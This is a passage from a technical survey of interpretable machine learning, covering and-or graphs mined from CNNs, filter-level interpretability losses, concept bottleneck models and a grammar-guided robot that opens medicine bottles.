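People have to name the parts, which takes time. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, introduced a system that chooses which images to ask about, so that it needs only a few answers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) describe the system more fully in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*.

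Their and-or graph describes one named part, such as a sheep's head, in four layers:

| Layer | Kind of node | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | Or-node | Sheep's head |
| Part template | And-node | Black head seen from the side |
| Latent pattern | Or-node | The eye, or the neck as context |
| Network unit | Terminal node | One position in one filter's feature map |

Parsing starts at the bottom of the graph. For each latent pattern, the algorithm picks the best-scoring unit within a square region of the filter's feature map, so a part such as an eye can be a little higher or lower than usual. It scores a template by adding up the scores of its latent patterns and favoring arrangements close to the usual one, and it places the template where this total is highest. It then chooses the highest-scoring template for the semantic part.

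A person supplies the first two layers by drawing a box around the part and saying which template it belongs to. The algorithm then finds the latent patterns by searching through combinations of filter and position and keeping those that respond strongly in the boxed examples, appear often in images without boxes, and lie close to the part. Because the network learned its filters from a very large number of images, a pattern chosen from one boxed tiger's head should work on other tigers' heads.

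At each step, the system shows a person an image with its predicted template and box. The person gives one of five answers:

- the prediction is correct;
- the template is right but the location is wrong;
- both are wrong;
- the part needs a new template;
- the part is not in the image.

After any of the three middle answers, the person draws the correct box. The system then improves an existing branch of the graph or, if the template is new, grows a new branch.

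The choice of image depends on how much the answer should help with all the others. The system converts the graph's score for each image into a probability that the part is present, and compares this with the proportion of earlier answers in which it was present. The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The system then predicts how much a box on image I would reduce the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues ignored the small chance that the part was missing, and the expected gain then works out as approximately

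gain(I) ∝ gap(I) × Σ exp(−4 · d(I, I′))

The gap is the difference between I's score and the average score of images that already have answers, so it is large when the graph explains I poorly. The sum runs over all images I′ with the same predicted template, including I, and d measures how different two images look to the network.

Suppose a dog in a strange pose has a gap of 5 and ten similar images, each at a distance of 0.5. Its gain is 5 × (1 + 10 × 0.135) = 11.8. A dog in a common pose has a gap of 2, but 40 similar images at a distance of 0.1, so its gain is 2 × (1 + 40 × 0.670) = 55.6. The system asks about the second dog, even though the graph explains the first one less well.

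The results on bird images show how much the questions matter. The part is the bird's forehead, and error is again the distance between the predicted and true centres, divided by the object's diagonal. Fast R-CNN is a well-known object detector of the period.

| Method | Boxed parts | Questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN | 60 | none | 0.199 |
| Earlier and-or graph, random images | 20 | none | 0.108 |
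| And-or graph with questions | 10 | 28 | 0.063 |
| And-or graph with questions | 20 | 112 | 0.043 |

With the number of boxes held at 20, choosing the images cut the error by more than half. A person had to answer 112 questions to produce those boxes, so their number understates the work. Checking a prediction is presumably quicker than drawing a box, but it still takes time. The system also needed boxes around whole animals, which are much more common in image collections than boxes around parts.

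Zhang and colleagues claim similar or better results than Fast R-CNN with between a sixth and a third of the part annotations. Their results support this well for locating the centres of parts. Across heads, necks and noses of six animals, the and-or graph with ten annotated boxes had a lower average error than Fast R-CNN with 30. The support is weaker for predicting whole boxes, where they combined the graph with Fast R-CNN. With ten annotations, the combination got 33.0% of the boxes right on the six animals, compared with 45.7% for Fast R-CNN alone with 30. The combination needed 20 annotations to do better than Fast R-CNN, and 30 on a larger set of 30 animals.

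People defined the graph's top two layers, so a reader can understand them. The lower layers are too large to inspect by hand. After ten annotations, the average part had about six templates, each template had about 3,800 latent patterns, and each pattern had about 94 units to choose from. The practical way to correct a template is to give another answer and let the algorithm choose the patterns again.

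Such a correction improves only the part finder. Zhang and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed so that learning a new part does not disturb those already learned. This also leaves classification accuracy unchanged. If the network misclassifies a sheep as a goat, correcting the box around the animal's head does not change that classification.

### Training each filter to respond to one part

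The remaining approach changes the network itself. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a term to the training objective that pushes each filter in the late layers to respond only to one part of one category. A longer version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), adds tests of what this term contributes. Neither version requires part labels.

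For a feature map of n × n units, the method sets up n² + 1 templates (here, grids of ideal responses). Each of the first n² has a peak at a different position μ and falls to negative values further away. The last is negative everywhere and represents a missing part. The probability of a feature map x given a template T_μ is

p(x | μ) = exp(Σ x_ij · T_μ,ij) / Z_μ

so a map fits well if its strong responses lie near the peak and it has few elsewhere. Z_μ is the sum of the numerator over all the feature maps. The loss for one filter is

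Loss = −Σ_μ p(μ) Σ_x p(x | μ) · log[p(x | μ) / p(x)]

This is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and part positions. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another, so training lowers the loss by making the map a better guide to where the part is, or whether it is there at all. The same loss can be written as

Loss = −H(Ω) + H(present or absent | X) + Σ_x p(present, x) · H(position | x)

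H(Ω) is the entropy of the positions before the network sees an image. It is constant, so training affects only the other two terms:

H(present or absent | X) = −Σ_x p(x) · [p(present | x) log p(present | x) + p(absent | x) log p(absent | x)]

H(position | x) = −Σ_μ p(μ | x, present) · log p(μ | x, present)

The inter-category entropy is low when the feature map shows clearly whether the image belongs to the filter's category. A map that fits "present" and "absent" equally well contributes 1 bit, while one that fits "present" with probability 0.99 contributes only 0.08 bits. The spatial entropy is low when the filter responds in one place. A filter that responds equally to a cat's head and leg has a spatial entropy of 1 bit, which falls to zero if the filter responds to only one of them.

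During training, the algorithm assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. It uses the template centred on the filter's strongest response for images in that category, and the "missing" template for all others. The algorithm corrects each filter using both the filter loss and the ordinary classification error. A mask layer multiplies each feature map by the template centred on its strongest response and sets negative results to zero, which removes stray responses both during training and afterwards.

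For six animals, Zhang, Wu and Zhu measured how often a filter's strongest responses overlapped a labelled part such as the head or torso. The average rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in the older AlexNet. Location instability in VGG-16 fell from 0.139 to 0.096.

In the longer version's tests, however, VGG-16 with the mask layer but without the filter loss had an instability of 0.094, so the loss made no useful difference to that score. The loss had a clearer effect on the responses before masking. With it, 57% of the total response in VGG-16 fell within the area that the mask keeps, compared with 37% without it. Filters also became much more specific to their category. In one version of VGG-16, the average peak response was about 12 times as strong on a filter's own category as on others, compared with three times without the loss.

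The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table compares the modified networks with the original ones (VGG-M and VGG-S are smaller networks related to VGG-16).

| Task | Network | Original, % | Interpretable, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal against other images, 30 animals | VGG-16 | 98.58 | 96.67 |
| One animal against other images, six animals | VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 |
| Birds against other images | VGG-16 | 98.91 | 96.51 |
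| Which of six animals | VGG-16 | 89.71 | 91.60 |
| Which of six animals | VGG-M | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| Which of six animals | VGG-S | 78.15 | 86.13 |

The losses in the first three rows are substantial, though they look small. In the second row, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%. On the six-animal task, VGG-16 gained about 2 percentage points, VGG-M about 6 and VGG-S about 8. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that filters with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier, but the gains could also come from the modified networks' additional convolutional layer. The researchers added an ordinary layer to the original networks when they compared stability but not when they compared accuracy, so the accuracy comparison cannot show that readable filters caused the improvement.

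Six animals are also an easy case for this method. The loss assigns each filter to one category, and VGG-16 has 512 filters in its top layer, so 200 species of bird would get two or three filters each. The loss also assumes that categories do not share parts, but bird species do: song sparrows and many other birds have striped chests. A reader would want a filter that responds to the stripes on all of them, which the loss discourages. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left filters for shared parts to future work.

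When people labelled the filters of a network that recognises cats, 56% corresponded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. Zhang and Zhu describe a decision tree, built on the same kind of filter, that estimates how much each part contributed to a particular answer. When the network raises a false alarm, the filters can show which patch of background it mistook for an eye. Some filters, though, cover regions without a name, such as the join between torso and tail.

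The network uses these filters to compute its answer, unlike the nodes of an explanatory graph, so switching one off could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the filters were readable, but not whether a person could correct an answer by editing them. Such an edit would be awkward because each filter produces a grid of responses, not a single score like the one the photographer changed in the sparrow example. Half of a cat network's filters also respond to eyes, so there is no single entry for "eye" to change.

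These results are for networks designed between 2012 and 2014. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks, whose skip connections add one layer's output to a later layer's and so mix different filters' patterns in one feature map. Most current vision models have skip connections, so the results are weak evidence of how well the loss would work on them.

### Making the graph the network

Tianfu Wu and colleagues built and-or structure into the network's computation. A detector they published in 2017 outputs a bounding box and a parse tree for each object, according to Zhang and Zhu. In AOGNets, which Xilai Li, Xi Song and Wu published in 2019, the and-or graph determines how the layers connect. An AOGNet divides the channels of a feature map into slices and treats them like the words of a sentence. Terminal nodes process runs of neighbouring slices, and-nodes join two shorter runs into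 a longer one, and or-nodes add the outputs of the different ways of forming the same run.

Li and colleagues reported that AOGNets were more accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, than ResNets and DenseNets, two leading families of network at the time. And-or structure therefore need not make a network less accurate, but it doesn't make one readable either. The slices are groups of numbers rather than parts of an object, and an or-node adds up its alternatives instead of choosing one, as a grammar would. A person can see from the graph how an AOGNet combines its channels, but will not find a branch called "head" or "wing" to inspect or correct.

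## Choosing concepts and training a classifier that decides through them

People tried to name the filters in Zhang, Wu and Zhu's networks after training, and some filters never got a name. The developer of a concept bottleneck model instead chooses named concepts before training. Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit for each concept on a list, and penalised wrong concept values during training. That layer is the last part of the concept detector g, and everything after it belongs to the label predictor f. Since f receives only the concept values, the choice of concepts limits what the classifier can do. How the two stages are trained affects how closely each value matches the concept it is named after.

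### Training the two stages

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its true answer y. The concept loss L_C adds up the errors in the predicted concept values, and the task loss L_Y measures the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, with sums over all training examples:

| Scheme | The detector g minimises | The label predictor f minimises |
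|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)] | The same sum, at the same time |

Independent training suits correction because the label predictor learns from true concept values, which are also what a careful person enters. In normal use, however, it receives the detector's estimates, which are probabilities in the independent model of *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Independent training also lets developers use different data for the two stages. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues trained a detector for six bird concepts on 28,470 concept values, and a label predictor for two sparrow species on only 51 birds.

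With sequential training, the label predictor can adjust to the detector's mistakes. If the detector often misses the stripes on song sparrows, the label predictor can give more weight to the beak. It can also learn that a score of 0.3 for stripes usually means a striped bird. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, points out that a person who enters a correction does not know what values the detector typically produces. The correction can therefore have unexpected effects.

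Joint training favours the accuracy of the answer, because the detector can adjust its concept values to help the label predictor. The weight λ on the concept loss limits this. Suppose the detector gives a striped song sparrow a probability of 0.9 for stripes. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value, here −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Lowering the probability to 0.1 would raise this loss to 2.30, but it might also help the label predictor separate the bird from a similar one and cut the task loss by 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the change would reduce the total loss, because the weighted concept loss would rise by only 0.022. With λ = 1, it would rise by 2.2, and training would keep the probability of stripes high. Such trades are one source of leakage, in which a concept's value carries useful information that is not part of its meaning.

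When λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 0, the model is opaque. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. A weight of 0.01 on the X-rays produced the faulty model whose grades became slightly worse when it received true concept values, so a weight that works for one task may not work for another. Knab and colleagues found that no training scheme dominates the field.

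### Hard and soft concept values

For a yes-or-no concept, the detector produces a probability. The model can pass on this probability (a soft value) or round it to 0 or 1 (a hard value). *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also describes a compromise in which the model draws many random sets of zeros and ones according to the probabilities and averages the resulting answers.

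Suppose the detector gives stripes a probability of 0.6. The label predictor gives song sparrow a probability of 0.9 when the value for stripes is 1, and 0.2 when it is 0. A hard value rounds 0.6 up to 1, so the prediction is 0.9, which does not reflect the detector's uncertainty about the stripes. Sampling gives an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With a soft value of 0.6, a standard logistic label predictor gives about 0.68.

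Soft values usually make the answers more accurate, but they can also allow more leakage, because the difference between 0.61 and 0.64 can carry information unrelated to stripes. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) describe hard values combined with independent training as much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate.

A value near zero is ambiguous in either form. Knab and colleagues distinguish weak evidence that a concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, and no information. A plain chest and a chest hidden behind a branch can both produce a zero for stripes, although only the plain chest is evidence that the bird is not a song sparrow. Other concepts, such as the X-ray findings, are graded, so a higher number means a more severe finding, not a more certain one.

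### The knee and bird experiments

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have or are at risk of knee arthritis. The classifier had to predict the grade, from 0 to 3, that a radiologist gave each X-ray. The ten concepts were five findings on each side of the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs on the thigh bone and on the shin bone, and hardening of each bone. The researchers dropped eight other findings, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them, which left too few examples to learn from. Including these findings also made the predicted grades less accurate.

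The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs. For both tasks, the opaque model had the same layers as the others, including the narrow layer, but was trained only on the answers. The X-ray columns below give root-mean-square errors. An opaque model doesn't predict concepts, so its concept errors come from probes.

| Model | Arthritis grade | Wrong species, % | X-ray concepts | Wrong bird concepts, % |
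|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Opaque | 0.441 | 17.5 | 0.680 | 9.3 |

Koh and colleagues call the accuracy of bottleneck and opaque models comparable. This is right for the X-rays, where all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the opaque one, but generous for the birds. On the birds, the sequential model made almost 40% more errors than the opaque model, and the joint model made about 14% more. Joint training removed most of that gap without making the concepts less accurate.

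To measure the value of corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. They corrected the X-ray concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting just two concepts made the predictions much more accurate. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any correction but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected, as its training would suggest.

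On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, because a person looking at a wing would report its colour once rather than answer a separate question about each colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. They corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections probably had little to do with the bird in question.

The independent model again gained most, partly because the sequential and joint models for birds passed on log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error rate before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the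 normal joint model.

These gains for birds are optimistic because the "true" values came from a table with one entry per species, so anyone supplying them would effectively have known the species already. A real user would have to judge each bird from a single photograph and would sometimes be wrong.

Concepts can also reduce the number of training examples needed. On the X-rays, the sequential model matched the opaque model with about a quarter of the data, though the birds showed no such saving. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which all the relations are linear. The input has d numbers, there are k concepts, and the number of training examples is very large. They compared the excess errors, which are the errors beyond what noise makes unavoidable, of an independent bottleneck model and an opaque model:

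excess error of bottleneck model / excess error of opaque model ≤ [(k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answers and σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts. With ten concepts and 1,000 input numbers, the limit is 0.10 when σ_C² is a tenth of σ_Y² and 0.51 when the two are equal. A short list of reliable concepts therefore helps most, provided that the answer depends on them.

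In a final experiment, the researchers pasted images of each species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The opaque model misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models did so in 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, so during training a concept such as stripes appeared against many backgrounds, while each species appeared against only one. The advantage depends on this sharing, because a concept found in only one species would have been just as easy to confuse with its background.

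### Concept labels from people

Knab and colleagues separate choosing which concepts to use from deciding how to recognise them in the data, two decisions that developers often make together. Koh and colleagues relied on people for both, which is expensive. The original bird data have 312 attributes for each of the 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million answers. A single crowdworker, usually not a bird expert, gave each answer, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown.

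Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave it to every crow photograph. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112. This second step also removes any mark unique to one species, even though that mark might be the best way to identify the species.

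The vote replaces random mistakes with systematic ones. Males and females of a species can look different, as can young birds and adults. If 60% of the photographs of a species show males with a red patch and 40% show females without one, every female is labelled as having the patch. A bird photographed from behind still gets a label for its chest. Training then penalises the detector for correctly reporting that the patch is missing or the chest is out of sight. The detector can avoid the penalty by recognising the species from other clues and reporting its usual features. "Striped chest" then comes to mean "belongs to a species that usually has a striped chest", and low error on these labels would not reveal the difference.

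The X-ray labels describe individual knees, so they do not have this problem, but some of them are assumed. Radiologists recorded the detailed findings, except joint-space narrowing, only for people who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers set these findings to zero for everyone else. A single radiologist read most of the findings, and at least two readers assessed the overall grade.

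### Lists from a language model

In most domains, nobody has labelled the concepts. Developers now often ask a language model which visible features identify each class, and combine the replies into one list. A vision-language model then scores every training image for every entry. The usual choice is CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space:

score of concept j for image x = cosine of the angle between the vector for x and the vector for the name of j

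Some methods train a detector to reproduce these scores, while others pass the scores straight to the label predictor. An object detector can instead search for the concept and draw a box around it, which gives a yes-or-no label and shows where the evidence is.

These methods take hardly any human labour to set up, but checking the results still takes some. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports that 477 crowdworkers checked automatically generated concept lists at a cost of $2,100, with three judgements per concept. This was cheaper than labelling every photograph, but the workers judged only the concepts, not each concept's value on every image.

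A language model that lists concepts from class names makes predictable mistakes. It may list a bird's song or nesting habits, which photographs don't show, and it may miss cues specific to the images at hand. It also produces terms such as "object" and "entity" that fit almost anything. To remove these general terms, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, placed the concepts in a curved space where general terms lie near the centre and specific ones further out, then deleted roughly the most central 20%.

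Even a good list of concepts can be scored badly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, isolated this problem by giving every method the same list, taken from data that people had labelled. The data were computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, photographs of celebrities and the CUB birds. The table compares three models' labels with the existing ones. The first number in each pair is precision, the share of the model's labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of the existing labels that the model found.

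| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

A person would find the shapes the easiest of the three, yet all the models did badly on them. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training images. The high scores on birds measure agreement with the 112 CUB attributes, which have the weaknesses described above.

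Models with poor concept labels sometimes still gave accurate answers. Label-free concept bottleneck models, which rely on CLIP's scores, identified the birds about as well as a model trained on the human labels, with F-measures of 0.68 and 0.69. But they scored only 0.25, against 0.91, on how well their concept predictions ranked images with a concept above images without it. When the task was to say whether a picture of shapes contained a red pill, the label-free model scored 0.96 for its answers and only 0.31 for its concepts, while the model with human labels scored 0.99 on both. Testing only the answers would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

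Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are not yet an accurate substitute for high-quality expert labels. Their evidence supports this for the labelling models that concept-bottleneck developers commonly used at the time. They did not test larger models, which might label better but would cost much more to run on every training image. The gap between Grounding DINO's results on birds and on shapes is another reason not to generalize. A developer could have people label a small sample, measure how well the model agrees with them on each concept, and pay for more human labels only where agreement is low.

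*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a newer object detector, OWLv2, to look only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's own class. This saves work and avoids some false detections, but every other concept counts as absent. If the language model omits stripes for some species, its striped birds are all labelled as having none, so the error again applies to the whole species. The paper's model was on average 3.94 percentage points less accurate than CLIP after training on the target data. A second detector turns each class name into concept values, and the model picks the class whose values best match the image's. Because classes don't have separately trained weights, a user can add one by typing its name.

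### Concepts found first and named later

The third source of concepts is the network itself. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first one's internal values as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and a person or another model names it by examining the images in which it is strongest or by finding the closest word in a vocabulary.

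This approach needs no initial concept list or concept labels, and it can find cues that experts had not thought of, but the developer cannot control which concepts it finds. A doctor who wants a value for joint-space narrowing may find no pattern for it. According to Knab and colleagues, the collections often contain hundreds or thousands of patterns, which are difficult to inspect. The patterns' names can also be wrong, and Cagliyan and colleagues warn that matching patterns to a fixed vocabulary can produce names that are brittle or too general.

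*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a way to check discovered patterns against labels. The method names the patterns and merges those whose names mean the same thing. It compares the names by placing each in a sentence that mentions the domain, since "crown" means something different for birds than for jewellery. It then builds a set of images with labels for some of the concepts and trains a new detector on those labels, followed by a label predictor. It draws the images with and without each concept from across the classes, so that the concept does not become another name for one class. Majority voting within species had the opposite effect on the bird labels.

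Automatically named concepts still need to be checked. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that both discovery methods and definitions from language models can add noise to the concept labels, and that this noise is difficult to quantify. That is a reason to test new methods on artificial data, where the true concepts are known.

### How many concepts to use

Classifiers and their users work best with different numbers of concepts. Bogani and colleagues gave their participants only six concepts, three typical of each of the two sparrow species, to reduce mental effort. They cite 2023 work by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggesting that people may find models with many concepts impractical. The six-concept model identified 81.4% of the test birds correctly.

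Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 possible combinations, so they cannot distinguish 200 species. At least eight are needed, and real lists have to be much longer because useful features overlap and detectors make mistakes. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 attributes for 200 species, with a weight for each attribute-species pair, or 22,400 weights.

Developers can keep the full list of concepts but make each answer depend on only a few. They add a penalty that pushes most of the label predictor's weights to zero, so a user asking why the model chose song sparrow may have to read five or ten concepts instead of 112. This shorter explanation does not help the user check whether the detector missed a concept elsewhere on the list.

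Very long lists also weaken the bottleneck itself. Shi and colleagues explain this for a model in which both stages are linear. Let φ(x) be the features that the network extracts from an image. The detector multiplies them by a matrix W_C and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_F:

answer scores = W_F · W_C · φ(x)

An opaque classifier would compute W · φ(x). Suppose there are 512 features and 512 concepts, and the developer fills W_C with random numbers. This matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so setting W_F to W · W_C⁻¹ reproduces the opaque classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are named. This helps explain why label-free models can reach high accuracy with lists of up to ten thousand concepts, and why Debole and colleagues measured lower accuracy on birds when they restricted the same methods to 112 concepts.

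If a concept set omits something the answer depends on, the model either loses accuracy or the missing information ends up hidden in the values of other concepts. Developers usually discover this only after training. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes an entropy-based measure for judging before training how well a set of concepts suits a task. *AnyBottle* (2026) offers a method for keeping only the concepts a task needs.

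### Changing the form of the bottleneck

Most concept bottleneck models still resemble Koh and colleagues' original. In Knab and colleagues' survey, over 80% of the papers deal only with images, and most models pass graded concept values to a linear label predictor. The main alternatives change the form of the concept values, give the label predictor additional inputs, change how the predictor works, or drop the fixed list of concepts.

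*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) replaces the single number for each concept with a vector. The model computes one vector for when the concept is present and another for when it is absent, then mixes them according to the concept's probability. If a person says that a bird's chest is striped, the model uses only the "present" vector. The vector can hold details that a yes or no would lose, such as how broad the stripes are. In tests on CUB with only some of the 112 attributes, these models lost little accuracy, while models with one number per concept lost more. But a person can read only the probability, and can't tell from the vector itself whether it describes the stripes or some other part of the bird.

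Another remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is to give the label predictor additional, unnamed values. *Concept Embedding Models* compares its own design with a hybrid of this type, which also coped well with missing concept labels but responded poorly when people corrected its concepts. Information in the unnamed values can bypass a correction, just as it can when the final stage receives the raw image alongside the concepts. Unnamed values are safer if the developer limits what information they can carry, and some recent methods in Knab and colleagues' survey train them to hold only what the named concepts miss.

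Rules can replace the weighted sum in the label predictor. A linear predictor adds up evidence, so it cannot express a condition such as "safe if exactly one of the two valves is open". A rule can, and a person can read it and object to it. Rules work most naturally with hard values, which makes the detector harder to train. They also do not guarantee that the concepts have their intended meanings. If the detector reports every open valve as closed and every closed valve as open, the rule still gives the right answer every time, because exactly one valve is closed whenever exactly one is open. Training on the answers alone would never correct this type of failure, which Knab and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut.

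Uyterlinde and colleagues add a hierarchy to the list of concepts. An ordinary bottleneck treats "dog" and "animal" as unrelated, so "dog" can be present while "animal" is absent. In their model, a specific concept lies inside the region of the more general one, and removing "animal" also removes "dog". The hierarchy restores an and-or graph's relation between a general kind and its more specific kinds, but it does not represent parts or the order of steps.

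Bottlenecks can also consist of words. In text classification, a language model can score a restaurant review for concepts such as "overpriced" before deciding whether the review is positive. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses a written summary instead of a fixed list of concepts. The summary describes what a student knows, inferred from the student's earlier answers. It might state that the student can multiply fractions but not add them. The model then has to predict the student's answers to new questions from this summary. A fixed list would have to include every possible misunderstanding in advance.

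Cagliyan and colleagues use the same idea for images. A multimodal model writes several captions for each photograph, and a program replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the class from each caption and averages the results. To find the concepts behind the classifier's decisions, the researchers delete phrases from the captions, measure how much the score for the correct class falls, and group the influential phrases by meaning. A person can correct the model by editing a caption.

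Cagliyan and colleagues describe this design as free of leakage by construction, because the classifier receives only text and its training cannot alter the captions. Training therefore cannot hide extra information in the decimals of a concept score. But the captioning model may recognise the species and describe how such birds usually look, including a chest that the photograph does not show. Deleting the species name from the caption would not remove that description.

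## Giving a robot or a game-playing agent a plan that people can read

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer for each input, a robot has to choose a series of actions, each of which changes its next sensor readings. To read a robot's policy, people therefore need to see the order of its steps as well as the reasons for each choice. The UCLA team's robot followed an and-or graph, but the graph only names the steps. "Push the cap" doesn't specify how hard to push or how to tell that the cap has come loose. The robot has to get that information from its sensors, whose raw output means little to most people.

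### The medicine-bottle robot

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to open medicine bottles. In a video, a hand pushing down on a cap looks much like a hand resting on it, so the demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors and 15 motion sensors, which recorded how hard each part of the hand pressed and how the fingers moved. They gave 64 demonstrations: 29 on a bottle without a lock, 23 on one with a push-and-twist cap, and 12 on one with a pinch-and-twist cap.

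Tu and colleagues' grammar-induction algorithm built an and-or graph from the labelled action sequences. One sequence in the paper starts with approach, grasp, push, twist, let go and move, repeats parts of this cycle, and ends with pull. The graph can choose the robot's next action on its own, using

P(next action | actions so far) = P(actions so far, then next action) / P(actions so far)

Each probability on the right is the chance that a sequence from the grammar begins with those actions. Suppose 40% of the grammar's sequences begin with "approach, grasp" and 10% begin with "approach, grasp, push". A robot that has just grasped the cap then pushes with probability 0.25. The planner picks each action at random according to these probabilities, because always picking the most likely action would leave it no flexibility. But the planner doesn't use sensor readings, so it may try to pull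 off a cap that is still locked.

A neural network supplies the missing information from touch. It has to deal with the difference between a five-fingered hand and a simple gripper, which produce very different readings for the same action. It does this in three parts:

1. One part compresses the 80 numbers that describe a person's hand (26 forces and 54 measurements of its pose) into eight.
2. Another takes four numbers from the robot (the gripper's position and three forces) and estimates the eight numbers that a person's hand would have produced at the same point. It learns this from pairs of robot and human actions that had the same result.
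3. The last part takes these eight numbers and the current action, and gives a probability for each possible next action.

The touch network responds to what is happening at the cap, but it has no memory beyond the current action, so it could twist a cap, let go and twist again without ever going on to the next step. People also cannot read its eight numbers as concepts.

### Combining the plan with touch

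An invented example shows how the two predictions work together. The robot has just pushed on a cap, and three actions are possible.

| Next action | Grammar | Touch network | Product | Product, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Twist | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Pull | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Using the touch network alone, the robot would push again, but the grammar gives a high probability to a twist after a push, so the robot twists. A more confident prediction from the touch network could outweigh the grammar. If the network gave 0.95 to push, 0.04 to twist and 0.01 to pull, push would have the highest combined probability, at 0.74.

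The robot uses a generalized Earley parser, which scores whole sequences of actions. An ordinary Earley parser requires a known sequence of steps as input. The generalized version instead takes a probability for every possible action at every moment and searches for the most probable sequence that the grammar allows. It builds a tree of possible beginnings and repeatedly extends the one that currently looks most probable.

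In the worked example from Edmonds and colleagues, the action after a grasp may be a push or a pinch. Under the grammar alone, the push has a probability of 0.6 and the pinch 0.4. Once the parser includes the sensor data, "grasp, pinch" has a probability of 0.119 and "grasp, push" has 0.060, so the parser extends the pinch first. "Grasp, pinch, twist" has a probability of 0.058, just below the 0.060 for "grasp, push", so the parser goes back to try the push. "Grasp, push, twist" reaches only 0.009, so the parser returns to the pinch.

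This method was originally for analysing recorded video, where past actions are uncertain too. A clear view of a later action can settle whether an earlier, blurred one was a push or a pinch. But a robot's past actions are known, so after each action the parser sets that action's probability to one and discards every sequence that contradicts it.

### Old bottles and new ones

The robot made 31 attempts on each of five bottles. Three had been used in the demonstrations. The other two, one without a lock and one with a push-and-twist cap, differed from those three in size, shape and feel. The combined system had the highest success rate on every bottle. Across all five, it did significantly better than the grammar alone (P = 0.0015) and the touch network alone (P < 0.001).

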